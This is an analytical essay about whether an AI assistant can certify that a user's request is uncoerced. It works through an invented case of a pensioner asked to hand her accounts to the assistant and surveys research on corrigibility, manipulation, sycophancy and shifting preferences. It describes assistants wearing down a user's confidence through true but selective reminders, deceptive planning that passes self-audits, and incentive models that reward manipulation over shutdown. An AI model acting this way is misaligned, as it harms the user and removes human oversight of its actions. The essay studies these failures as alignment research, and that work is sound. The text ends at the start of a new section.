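# Can an AI verify that a person's request is uncoerced when the AI may have influenced that person?

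## What would an AI have to establish to call a request uncoerced?

Under many proposals for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under human control, the system advises and carries out instructions, while a person makes the important decisions, including whether the system should get more authority. This works only if the person decides freely. Lawyers, doctors and bankers have long experience of checking for this, but the check is harder for an AI assistant, which may have spent months advising the person whose request it now has to judge.

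In an invented case, Ruth is a seventy-four-year-old retired school secretary with a pension and some savings. She has discussed her money with an AI assistant most evenings for eight months. It explained a tax letter, caught a double-charged insurance premium, and asked after her hip. Until now it has prepared each payment and waited for her approval. One evening she writes that she is tired of approving things, that the assistant knows her affairs better than she does, and that it should take over the accounts and stop asking her. She means it, and nobody has threatened her.

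In a second version of the case, Ruth sends an identical message. This time her son Daniel, who owns the flat she lives in, has threatened to evict her unless she hands the money over to the assistant. He knows her password and plans to instruct the assistant himself from then on.

Either way, the request is serious because it removes the step at which somebody would notice a mistake. Ruth can dispute a wrong payment if she sees it, but she may not see it once she stops approving payments.

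### What can be wrong with a choice

Coercion means using threats or force to get someone to choose something, by making the consequences of refusing unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out the conditions that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1969. In simplified form, the coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and tells her that doing it will have a consequence that makes it worse for her than not doing it. She gives way partly because she believes him. Daniel meets every condition. He wants to stop Ruth from keeping control of her money, and eviction is a credible threat. The entry excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling, so Daniel would not be coercing Ruth if he only sulked. No one is coercing Ruth in the first version either, so her request there would qualify if "uncoerced" meant only the absence of coercion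 in this sense.

Persuasion gives a person reasons that she can examine and reject. An assistant that shows Ruth last year's late-payment fees and points out that automatic payments would have avoided them is persuading her. English law allows this, but not pressure that will "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment". Radcliffe Chambers' *Undue Influence and Duress* (2019) quotes that phrase from a judge in the old case of Hall v Hall.

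Manipulation steers someone's beliefs, wants or choices by means that bypass or exploit her judgment, often without her noticing. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that most people would recognise, and an assistant could use several of them on Ruth with little change. It could charm her into wanting to please it, dwell on something she fears, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she leans on its advice, for instance by bringing up a gas bill she forgot whenever she hesitates.

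In law, undue influence is influence, usually within a relationship of trust, that means a transaction can't fairly be treated as an expression of a person's free will. Courts ask how the person's intention came about. The House of Lords explained in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) that one person can misuse influence over another without any specific act of persuasion, because trust alone may lead the other person to agree to whatever the first proposes. This describes Ruth's eight months better than a threat or a trick would.

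Here, a voluntary choice is one that Ruth makes with understanding and without any of these defects. "Voluntary" also has a weaker sense. Thomas Hobbes held that agreements made out of fear are valid, and Aquinas did not think that acting from fear of a threat made an act involuntary. By that standard, Ruth acts voluntarily even under Daniel's threat, since she weighs eviction against her savings and picks the lesser evil. A check that used this standard would approve a request she made under his threat. A useful check has to catch any tainted request, meaning one that Ruth would not have made without coercion or improper influence, whether or not she knows it.

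### Three findings

An assistant that certifies Ruth's request as free asserts that the request comes from her, that no third party is forcing her, and that the assistant has not improperly shaped her wish. One of these claims can be false while another is true. If Daniel types the message while his mother is asleep, nobody has forced her, but the request is not hers. In the version with the threat, she types it herself and the fault lies with Daniel. In the original version, she types it and Daniel is blameless, so the remaining question is whether the assistant improperly shaped her wish during their eight months of conversation.

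The main ways to check that the message comes from Ruth are passwords, voice checks and a call to a number the bank already holds. Threats are harder to detect, since frightened people conceal them. Still, the assistant isn't suspected of making the threat, and the evidence exists independently of it, in places such as Daniel's text messages, a login from his laptop, or what Ruth tells a neighbour when he is out of the room. The assistant may be bad at finding that evidence, but a bank clerk who had never met the family could look for it.

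The assistant's own influence is a different kind of question because the assistant would be investigating itself. It wrote half of the conversation log. Ruth learned many of her reasons for the request from it, and she formed her low opinion of her own competence in conversations with it. Some of the most telling evidence may be things the assistant never said, such as a suggestion that Ruth consult an independent adviser. If someone asks the assistant to summarize the eight months, the summary will reflect its own selection of what mattered. The finding also depends on what Ruth would have wanted if the assistant had behaved differently, which no log records.

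The assistant may also gain from the answer, even without anything like greed. If its objective is to manage Ruth's money well by its own measure, her approvals slow it down. If its maker earns more from heavier use, the maker gains. Some of this is also true in Daniel's version, since the assistant ends up with the accounts there too, but in that version it did not produce the pressure it has to assess.

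*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It describes five situations in which a chatbot that speaks in a caring, personal voice can harm its user. One concerns autonomy, meaning whether a decision is the user's own. The danger may come from outside, through domestic violence, cultural pressure or poverty that has already narrowed the user's options. It may also come from the system's own design, if the system frames choices so that one of them feels like the user's own idea, or gradually takes over the deciding. The paper says the system should avoid becoming a tool of outside coercion and should keep other options visible where possible. If the system itself is the source, it should "design against the erosion it itself produces".

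A person under threat may state her decision firmly, and a person who has slowly handed over her judgment may be content. Xu and colleagues write that "both cases present as consent". They conclude that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, and that a system should never treat agreement as authorization. They would look at how the decision formed: whether Ruth had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed.

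This is clearly right about Ruth's two messages, since their wording is identical and gives no way to tell the cases apart. But the argument doesn't fully support the general claim. How much a "yes" reveals depends on how much more often free people say it than pressured people do, which Xu and colleagues did not measure. They call their framework normative rather than empirical and say that its requirements exceed what current systems reliably deliver. They also want systems to treat a user's description of her own situation as evidence. That is consistent with the rest of their view only if Ruth's account of how she came to agree counts as evidence even though her bare agreement counts for little.

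The procedure that Xu and colleagues propose has a larger gap, because it relies on the system to detect the warning signs, decide which situation it is in, and escalate severe cases. Users can contest its assessment. This is a reasonable division of labour when Daniel is the problem. But when the assistant is the problem, it has to detect its own influence, and the woman who could contest its assessment sees nothing wrong.

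### Honest error and deceit

This problem can arise even when an AI system doesn't lie. Suppose Ruth's assistant is honest, hides nothing and has no designs on her money. Its developers tuned it towards answers that users like, and systems tuned in this way have a documented tendency, called sycophancy, to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. In the second month, Ruth remarked that she was hopeless with figures, and the assistant sympathised. In the fourth, she forgot the gas bill, and it offered to keep an eye on the others. By the seventh, she was saying as a settled fact that she could not manage.

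If someone asks this assistant whether it influenced her improperly, it will search the log for a lie, a threat or an insult, find none, and report in good faith that it did not. Xu and colleagues explain why such a search finds nothing. In sycophancy "each response may be defensible", and the harm lies in the pattern of accommodation across many responses.

Now suppose that the assistant is deceptive. It has been trying to get the accounts from the start. In the fourth month it predicted that gently talking about forgetfulness would lead to this request in the ninth, and it chose its words for that purpose. The log and the assistant's report on it could still be exactly the same.

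Whether the honest or the deceptive assistant wrote the report matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on it, but it matters a great deal for what to do next. The honest assistant will help an outside reviewer and accept a better method of checking, while the deceptive one will look for a way around both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) records a hope among researchers that there is a sharp distinction between an AI that is truly corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the people in charge of it, and one that only appears so. Even if developers could draw that distinction perfectly, Ruth's honest assistant would count as corrigible and still be wrong about Ruth. The same paper suggests that monitoring by users may catch a deceptive system that is not yet capable enough to hide its deception,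 but the user here is Ruth, and she is asking to stop monitoring.

### Why a rule about free requests can be empty

The ban on manipulation goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the idea of a corrigible AI and listed four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds. Later work extends the idea from programmers to users, and so to Ruth, the assistant's principal (the person whose instructions it should follow).

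The second requirement bans manipulation because a system that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it if nobody changes the goal or switches the system off. By default, then, the system has an incentive to mislead anyone who might do either. Without the ban, the other requirements would be much less effective, because a system that can talk people out of correcting it never has to resist correction.

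The rule "act only on free requests" has the same weakness. It makes the assistant's authority depend on what Ruth asks for. If the assistant can get Ruth to ask for nearly anything, and also decides which of her requests count as free, the rule forbids almost nothing, because the assistant can first get her to make a request and then act on it.

Soares and colleagues put the incentive into a small model. An agent acts, the programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores points on its ordinary goal. If somebody does, it receives a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down. Now give the agent a manipulative first move that costs it χ points on its ordinary goal but raises the chance that nobody presses the button by δ. Write *p* for the chance that nobody presses it anyway, and *v* for what the manipulative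 move earns when nobody does. The agent does better by manipulating whenever

δ(*v* − *c*) > *p*χ

The left side is the gain from being stopped less often, and the right side is the price of the manipulation.

Manipulation can easily raise an assistant's expected score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let the "button" be Ruth's decision to keep approving payments. The assistant scores 100 if she gives up her approvals and 60 if she keeps them, and she is equally likely to do either, so its expected score is 80. A few well-placed reminders of the gas bill raise the chance that she gives them up from 50 to 70 percent, but lower the assistant's score in that case from 100 to 98. Its expected score is now 86.6. With the other numbers unchanged, the reminders would raise the expected score as long as the assistant scored less than 93 when she kept her approvals.

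Penalising manipulation does not reliably prevent it. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty leaves the agent's original incentive in place, so the agent will "search for exotic ways of affecting the programmer's beliefs" that the penalty's definition misses. A test for whether a request is uncoerced has the same weakness. If it checks only for threats and false statements, an AI can pass it while influencing the person with true reminders in a warm tone.

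The model describes an idealised agent that maximises expected utility, and a present-day chat assistant fits that description loosely at best. But the case of Ruth's honest assistant shows that the rule can fail without any calculation. Training that rewards pleasing answers can produce the same reminders with no plan behind them. Soares and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the inequality. An agent that takes extra care to make its subsystems correctable may reassure its programmers, making them less likely to press the button, without manipulating anyone. Similarly, an assistant that does good work for eight months makes Ruth more likely to hand over her accounts. So the fact that the assistant changed her mind does not settle whether it did so improperly.

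In the simple model, designers can remove the incentive altogether by setting *c* equal to the most the agent could earn if left running, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a button press. If they set *c* too high, the agent gains by provoking its own shutdown, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. *Human Control* (2023) reviews this approach and its successors and finds that making the agent indifferent does not fully produce corrigibility. A refined version removes the incentive to influence the instruction, but gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

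*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) instead proposes making correctability the system's only aim. Its imagined agent steps out of the path of a car because damage would make it harder for its principal to correct it, and when the principal tells it to kick a puppy, it asks why. Such an assistant would presumably ask Ruth why she wants to give up her approvals, but her answer might consist largely of things the assistant had told her. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal proof that one design can be both useful and corrigible, under assumptions about human vigilance that it calls mild. After eight months of good service from the assistant, Ruth may be less vigilant than the proof assumes.

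Staying silent doesn't solve the assistant's problem either. Ruth needs to know about the late fees, the double charge and the risks of her request, and telling her about them influences her. A ban on manipulation therefore has to distinguish that kind of influence from the kind that compromises a request, and none of these formal proposals provides a criterion for doing so.

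## What makes a decision the person's own after an AI has influenced it?

Anyone who judges Ruth's request needs a standard for separating the influence that informed her from the influence that would taint the request. Some standards concern what the assistant did. Others concern how Ruth came to her wish, or compare her with an imagined Ruth whom the assistant had not influenced. Most of these standards are easy to apply to a lie or an overnight brainwashing, but harder to apply to eight months of remarks that were nearly all true and friendly.

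### What the assistant did

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on the system's incentives, its intent, the covertness of its influence and the resulting harm. They are interested in manipulation that no designer planned, which may well be Ruth's situation.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises its training reward. Researchers look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. If a path runs from the decisions to the reward through somebody's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. A diagram of Ruth's case would contain such a path if developers rewarded the assistant for completing payments without interruption. Mentioning the forgotten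 gas bill would lower her confidence, she would stop insisting on approvals, and the reward would rise. A checker can use the path to decide where to look, but it doesn't show that the assistant manipulated her, since limited training may keep a system from ever exploiting an incentive. Even without an incentive, an untrained system acting at random could manipulate someone by chance, though this is extremely unlikely.

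Intent would separate the honest assistant from the deceptive one. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about its inner life. Under one definition they review, a system intended an action it took if it had alternatives and none had a better expected result, given its model of the world and its goals. A checker can't easily apply this definition to a chat assistant, because nobody can simply read out the assistant's model of the world.

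The same review also describes an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and this idea looks more practical. Developers could run Ruth's assistant with simulated users who respond to talk of forgotten bills by checking their payments more closely. If the assistant then stopped mentioning forgotten bills, the reminders were probably serving a purpose. But if it kept mentioning them, that would not show that Ruth's request was her own. The honest assistant had no plan, and she may still have asked for something she wouldn't have wanted without its improper influence.

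Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. When she knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she meaningfully assents and coercion if she doesn't. The coercion label doesn't always fit, because Ruth could notice the reminders, dislike them and give in from weariness without anyone having threatened her.

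It is also unclear what Ruth would have to be unaware of. She knows that she is talking to an AI and that it mentions the gas bill. She may not know that it mentions the bill mainly when she hesitates, or that its developers tuned it towards answers that users like. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule can say which kind of ignorance counts. A checker can't simply ask her, because people misjudge what such systems do, and asking whether the assistant changed her mind may itself prompt her to say yes.

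Harm seems the most natural ingredient, but judging it requires a comparison. On one definition that the paper cites, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. A checker who compared Ruth with her earlier self would treat every change as damage, including her new understanding of the tax letter. It would be better to compare her with how she would have changed without the assistant, but somebody has to estimate that. Even with a perfect estimate, the checker would have to weigh fewer late fees against a lost chance to catch mistakes. How much that loss matters depends on how much Ruth values control over her money, which the assistant may have changed.

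Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises would then be manipulative by design, and that it would be useless if it stopped influencing the pupil. They also point out that a person can ask to be influenced, as the pupil may have done.

### How the wish was formed

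Philosophers who write about autonomy start with the person who has the desire. John Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended. Nothing may have impaired her reflection, and she must not be deceiving herself. Ruth need not have invented her wish from nothing, which is sensible because nobody's wishes arise that way.

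A checker could try this by showing Ruth a timeline of what she said about her own competence and how the assistant replied. If the pattern dismays her, the wish fails Christman's test. If it doesn't, the checker has to ask whether anything impaired her reflection. Something may well have, because she would be judging the timeline with a low opinion of her own competence that she formed in the conversations under review. If she says "It was right, I can't manage", that could be her honest judgment or a sign that her reflection was impaired.

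Alfred Mele, another philosopher, imagined two colleagues. One works tirelessly because of values she developed over many years. The other was more easygoing until brainwashers secretly gave her the same values, which she now endorses just as much. Mele argues that the brainwashed woman is not autonomous with respect to her new values, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life. If he is right, the checker cannot tell whether Ruth's decision is her own by examining her as she is today, and needs to know her history.

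Ruth's history lies between those two women's. She used her own judgment on every message and could have answered back, but the messages together may have worn that judgment down. To decide whether they did, a checker has to imagine what she would have thought with her judgment intact, so even a test of how the wish was formed needs a baseline.

### What she would have wanted otherwise

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews the baselines that alignment researchers have proposed and finds none that separates counsel from manipulation in a way a future AI could not evade. He wants this distinction so that he can give good motives to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level or higher ability across a wide range of tasks, built on principles loosely like the brain's.

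The simplest baseline is what Ruth would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms, who has tried to define corrigibility formally, proposed it in 2024 as a stopgap. His proposal penalises the AI for any difference between the person's values and the values she would have had if it had stayed inactive. Harms concedes that this penalises good advice as well as manipulation, and would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that Harms had understated the problem, because plain facts also change what people want. An assistant under a broad version of this penalty might avoid mentioning last year's late fees.

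Harms replied in the comments that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, not the person's plans for getting them. Driving home one evening, he learned that an accident had closed the road through a town, so he took a detour. The news changed his plan but not his values. His AI could therefore tell him that a shop had closed, but it shouldn't make him care more about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about them. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his objection, though he still sees no way to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AGI he studies.

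In Ruth's case, the distinction is useful for the late fees, which bear on how she pays her bills. It is less useful for her approvals. If she approved payments only to catch mistakes, learning that the assistant catches more of them changes a plan. If she approved them because she wanted to run her own affairs, the assistant's sympathy may have changed a value. She has probably never had to decide which reason was hers, and a single remark about the gas bill could change both the plan and the value.

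A baseline in which the assistant does nothing must also specify what would have been there instead. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem for systems that recommend posts. Removing such a system could mean showing random posts, showing the newest posts first, using a competitor's system or having no platform at all. Without the assistant, Ruth might have had an app that listed her bills without comment, a helpful neighbour or a drawer of paper statements, and in some of those cases she would have turned to Daniel. The baseline removes this assistant's influence on Ruth, but other people and circumstances would have influenced her instead, perhaps for the worse.

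Another baseline is what Ruth would conclude after ideal reflection, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The AI counsels her if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away from it. This would allow the late fees and the tax letter. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he raises doubts that he says he hasn't thought about much. He asks whether reflection would have a definite result, whether the result might be bad, and whether a person with infinite time might go mad. An AI that follows what an idealized Ruth would conclude might refuse correction from the real Ruth. Byrnes also has no idea what training would give a brain-like AGI this aim.

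What matters most in Ruth's case is that the assistant might not accept correction. If it believes an ideal Ruth would hand over the accounts, it can treat every push in that direction as advice, and nobody can ask the ideal Ruth whether the belief is true.

One commenter offers a more modest version, borrowed from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. People generally trust their own future opinions because they expect to have learned something by then. They make exceptions for when they will be drunk, will have forgotten things, or someone will have made them doubt their own mind. The commenter calls a change of opinion legitimate when it deserves that advance trust. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Before the eight months began, Ruth might well have trusted a later self who had learned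 what late payment costs, but she would have had less reason to trust one who felt incapable because an assistant kept agreeing that she was. Byrnes liked the word "legitimate" but thought it labels a complicated set of human preferences without defining them.

The remaining proposal relies on the assistant's aim instead of the imagined Ruth. The assistant should give her relevant information and have no preference about what she ends up wanting. If she changes her mind, at least nobody selected the information to change it in a particular direction. Byrnes says this fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it. He most needs AGI to discover important truths and explain them, and he doesn't think an AI can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. It has to notice her confusion and work out how to clear it up. Doing so steers her beliefs, which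 are entangled with her desires.

A commenter suggests that the AI should aim for the person to understand the evidence but be indifferent to what she concludes. This seems workable for Ruth's assistant. To explain a tax letter, it has to care whether she understands the letter, but not whether she keeps approving payments. Byrnes's objection is stronger for the scientific and strategic questions he has in mind, where understanding the argument is nearly the same as accepting the conclusion.

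Another commenter suggests that a manipulator has a fixed aim and so leads every listener to the same conclusion, while the result of a counsellor's advice depends on the person being counselled. This suggests comparing users. If careful and careless people alike end up asking the assistant to take over their accounts, something other than their circumstances may be driving the requests. The commenter admits that good advice can also make people converge. The comparison could also miss manipulation, since an assistant could sort its users into two groups and push each towards a different answer.

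### Can anyone define manipulation precisely?

Byrnes's current guess is that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility can't be defined precisely enough to stop a highly capable AI from getting round the definitions. Every wish has causes, such as an empty stomach or last night's conversation, but on his account people ordinarily think of a will as having none. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's free will and treat her as his instrument. Byrnes argues that the better an AI can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision came from that person or from their surroundings.

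He adds that people choose between the words "counsel" and "manipulation" partly by whether they like what happened. People who become skilled at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership. An AI with a sincere rule against manipulation might likewise shift people's norms gradually while classing everything it did as helpful advice. It could then certify in good faith that Ruth's request was uncoerced.

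Several commenters think Byrnes has given up too much. One points out that engineers can say what a thermostat-like system is controlling for without appealing to an uncaused will, and thinks a little work would rescue much of the ordinary way of thinking. Another describes deception as one party making statements that predictably cause false beliefs in another, who then acts on them in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This description doesn't depend on free will. Byrnes replied that his post had mostly covered such cases, under the headings of what the AI aims at and what a sympathetic observer would think. The description shows that part of the concept can be made precise, but it may not cover Ruth's case, because her assistant may have told her nothing false.

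A commenter whom others in the thread call John gives a bolder reply. He argues that a general intelligence has to split problems into smaller ones and hand them to parts of itself. One part could often do its job better by taking over another part and redirecting it, but if the parts did this all the time, the mind could never finish anything complicated. So any working general intelligence must contain some form of non-manipulation among its parts, and there may be one natural way to achieve it. John calls his argument frustratingly non-constructive because it provides a reason to think the concept exists but no definition of it.

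Byrnes gave the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. He thinks the person rejects that setting because the wish to look nice stays in the back of their mind, not because a separate drying module defers to that wish. He compared this to looking at one corner of a painting while staying aware of the rest. John replied that people do lose sight of the larger goal when the drying problem absorbs their attention. Byrnes agreed that this happens, and said that people notice the failure afterwards and learn from it.

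Even if John is right, his argument is of limited help in Ruth's case. The parts of one mind serve a common task, and when one part exceeds its role, the task visibly fails. Ruth and her assistant have no common task in that sense. The dispute is about what Ruth wants, so no outside result can show that the assistant exceeded its role.

Other commenters accept that there is no sharp line and doubt that this matters much. A user could tell her AI not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases for her to decide. One reader objected that the AI could then look for methods that he would recognise as manipulation from outside, but not while they were being used on him. Ruth might be in that position now. If someone had described those eight months to her in advance, she might have called some of it manipulation, but she now finds it kind.

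Byrnes wants a definition strict enough to serve as a goal for a system that may become far more intelligent than people, and he declines to comment on language models, the technology behind today's chat assistants. A less strict definition is enough for someone checking one request from one pensioner. Courts have handled undue influence cases without a definition that would meet his standard. But a checker shouldn't expect the assistant to apply "manipulation" as though the word had a fixed meaning.

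### When the wants themselves change

The tests so far compare what Ruth wants with what she would have wanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks which of a person's wants an AI should serve if it can change them. The paper starts with the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* giving the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward *R* for each step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward. *R* never changes, so the model assumes the person's wants don't change either.

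Carroll and colleagues replace this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. They add a set Θ of cognitive states. Each state θ in it covers whatever affects the person's judgment of what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

*T*(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

which means that the action aₜ can change both the situation s and the person θ. The reward for a step becomes *R*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), and the same step can earn different rewards depending on which θ does the judging. If no policy is best by the lights of every θ that the person could reach, the authors call the problem normatively ambiguous. Somebody then has to choose whose judgment counts, and the mathematics doesn't make that choice.

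Ruth's case is ambiguous in this way. To use invented numbers, she at first values keeping control of her accounts at 8 and handing them over at 3. After the assistant has influenced her, she values keeping control at 2 and handing them over at 9.

| | Keeps control | Hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's first wants | 8 | 3 |
| Ruth's wants after influence | 2 | 9 |

Suppose an assistant can either leave a person alone, in which case she keeps control, or influence her, in which case she hands control to it. If developers score the assistant by what she wants afterward, it gets 8 for leaving her alone and 9 for influencing her, so the scoring rewards it for changing what she wants. If they score it by what she wanted originally, it still gets 8 for leaving her alone but only 3 for influencing her.

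Influence takes time, so how far ahead the assistant plans also matters. Suppose the assistant scores each month by what Ruth wants in that month. A month of being left alone scores 8. Influencing her takes four months of slightly unpleasant reminders, which score 7 a month, and every month after that scores 9. Leaving her alone totals 48 over six months and 96 over a year, while influencing her totals 46 and 100. The assistant will therefore influence her if it plans a year ahead, but not if it plans only six months ahead.

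Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a setting where a person has two possible sets of wants and cannot return to the first after moving to the second. Suppose the long-run average reward after influence is higher than the best average available without it. Then a system that plans far enough ahead, and scores each moment by the person's wants at that moment, will always have an incentive to influence the person. Shorter planning does not reliably remove this incentive, because some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today but reduces trust later, and only a system that looks ahead takes that loss into account.

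A related and broader claim comes from Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argue that an AI which pursues what a person intends will come to change what she intends. In their formula, the AI picks the action that it expects the person to rate most highly given her intent *I*:

argmaxᵢ E_AI(H_eval(aᵢ), *I*)

Here aᵢ is a possible action and H_eval is the person's evaluation of it, which the AI usually has to predict from examples. The AI can score well by finding better actions, but also if the person comes to want simpler things or becomes easier to predict. Mitelut and colleagues expect the second route to be easier as problems grow harder. They think this follows from the design, even if the AI works as intended and doesn't seek power.

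The formula alone doesn't establish this, since an AI that treated *I* as fixed would gain nothing by changing it. The pressure arises when the AI's current choices affect the intent used to score it later, as in the DR-MDP. With that condition, the claim is plausible, and it describes Ruth's honest assistant well. The assistant tries to give her what she wants, and she gradually comes to want things that are easier for it to provide.

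### Eight ways to keep score

Scoring by Ruth's first wants would freeze them, even though it looks like the safe answer. Suppose her eyesight fails, and after a long talk with a friend and an independent adviser she decides she would rather someone else ran the accounts. Her values are again 2 and 9, but this time the assistant did not influence them. An assistant that still scores by her first wants gives handing over a 3. It will keep asking for her approval and, if it can, will talk her back into wanting control. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They note that asking people again from time to time may not solve it, because someone whose preferences an AI has already locked in may simply repeat them.

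Serving a person's original wants can also give the AI a reason to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates the life once he is living it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though every later version of him is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgment they use for θ. The third column below applies each notion to the choice between leaving Ruth alone and influencing her.

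| Notion | Whose wants count | What the assistant does with Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Influences her (9 against 8) | Rewards changing people if planning runs long enough |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Influences her (9 against 8) | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leaves her alone (8 against 3) | Locks wants in, and can still push people away from them |
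| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the AI | Leaves her alone, if her wants would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping wants improve, and can still influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Leaves her alone | May rule out nearly every useful action |
| Myopic reward | Hers at the next step only | Leaves her alone, unless influence pays at once | Allows quick tricks and makes the system less capable |
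| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | Leaves her alone | May permit nothing except inaction |

Constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability are the authors' own proposals. Under unambiguous desirability, they accept a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every θ. Among the accepted policies, they choose one for which no other scores higher under some θ without scoring lower under another. Influencing Ruth into handing over fails this test because it scores 3 by her first wants, while doing nothing scores 8, even though it scores higher by her later wants (9 against 2).

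A compromise might pass, such as letting the assistant pay the regular bills by itself while Ruth still approves anything above £200. Suppose Ruth would rate this arrangement 8 by her original preferences and 6 by her later ones, and would rate keeping full control 8 and 2. The compromise then leaves her no worse off by either set of preferences, and a checker can establish this without knowing which set is really hers. The rule becomes very strict when the assistant could change her preferences in many different ways, because an arrangement fails if it leaves her worse off by any of the resulting sets. In several of the authors' examples, only inaction passes.

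They find that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be of much use. They assume that the AI knows what the person wants and how those wants change, and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. Real assistants have to guess at all of this. The small, constructed examples prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would.

Carroll and colleagues also show that the same numbers can describe influence that looks sinister or influence that looks welcome, depending on the story behind them. Ruth's values could go from 8 and 3 to 2 and 9 because an assistant wore down her confidence, or because a patient assistant helped her get over an anxious habit of checking every payment three times. The right answer about her request would differ between the two cases, but the table of values would be the same, so measuring her values isn't enough to find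 that answer.

Mitelut and colleagues would protect a person's agency rather than her wants. They measure agency by adding up the goals still open to her, weighting each by how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to reach it. An action that closes off a goal carries a separate penalty, which can be too large for gains elsewhere to offset. By this measure, a handover that Ruth can cancel next week reduces her agency only a little, while one that leaves her unable to follow her own finances reduces it a lot, whatever she wants at the time. A checker could therefore use the measure even when the origin of her wish is unclear. But Mitelut and colleagues also argue that people are poor judges of their own loss of agency and that AI systems must increasingly do the evaluating. In Ruth's case, the assistant would then again be assessing its own effect on her.

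### Why later approval cannot settle it

Ruth's contentment a year after the handover would not show that the wish was hers. In the numbers above, her contentment is the 9, which appears whether the assistant advised her well or wore her down. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person is by definition happy, looking back, to have been brainwashed. The more completely an influence succeeds, the more the person approves of it afterwards. He concludes that people should make the judgment in advance, not in hindsight.

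Judging an influence in advance also has problems. People who start therapy agree beforehand to let someone change them, and one commenter considers this a clear case of influence without manipulation. Another replies that such consent is a prediction about a particular therapist and doesn't cover everything that therapist might do. Some clients later feel manipulated. Similarly, Ruth's agreement to use an assistant for her bills did not include agreeing to think less of herself afterward.

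Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. In the first week, someone could have asked Ruth how she wanted to handle her payments a year later and what would change her mind. Binding her to that answer would bring back the lock-in that comes with scoring by a person's initial preferences. It would be better to use her answer as a reason to ask for an explanation if her later request contradicts it.

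A commenter on Byrnes's post attributes another proposal, with low confidence, to the Alignment Research Center's theory team. Under this proposal, an AI should act only if the person's possible future selves would on the whole like the action, including the selves who would exist if the AI had done something else. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but the many selves who never saw it could ask an honest AI what that world would look like and would be appalled, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement. This removes the circularity because the selves who judge the influence include some who were never exposed to it.

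With Ruth the vote could be closer, because the self who heard eight months of reminders favours handing over control, while the self who never heard them favours keeping it. The result depends on how much weight each possible self receives, and the commenter acknowledges that choosing the weights is one difficulty with the proposal. A real checker can't consult the other selves. The nearest substitute is what Ruth wrote to her bank or told a friend before she had the assistant. That may be out of date, but the assistant didn't influence it.

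## What does the person's own confirmation show?

The simplest way to check Ruth's request is to ask her, "Is this your own decision?" A yes is evidence that it is, and a short calculation shows how much the strength of that evidence depends on what may have gone wrong.

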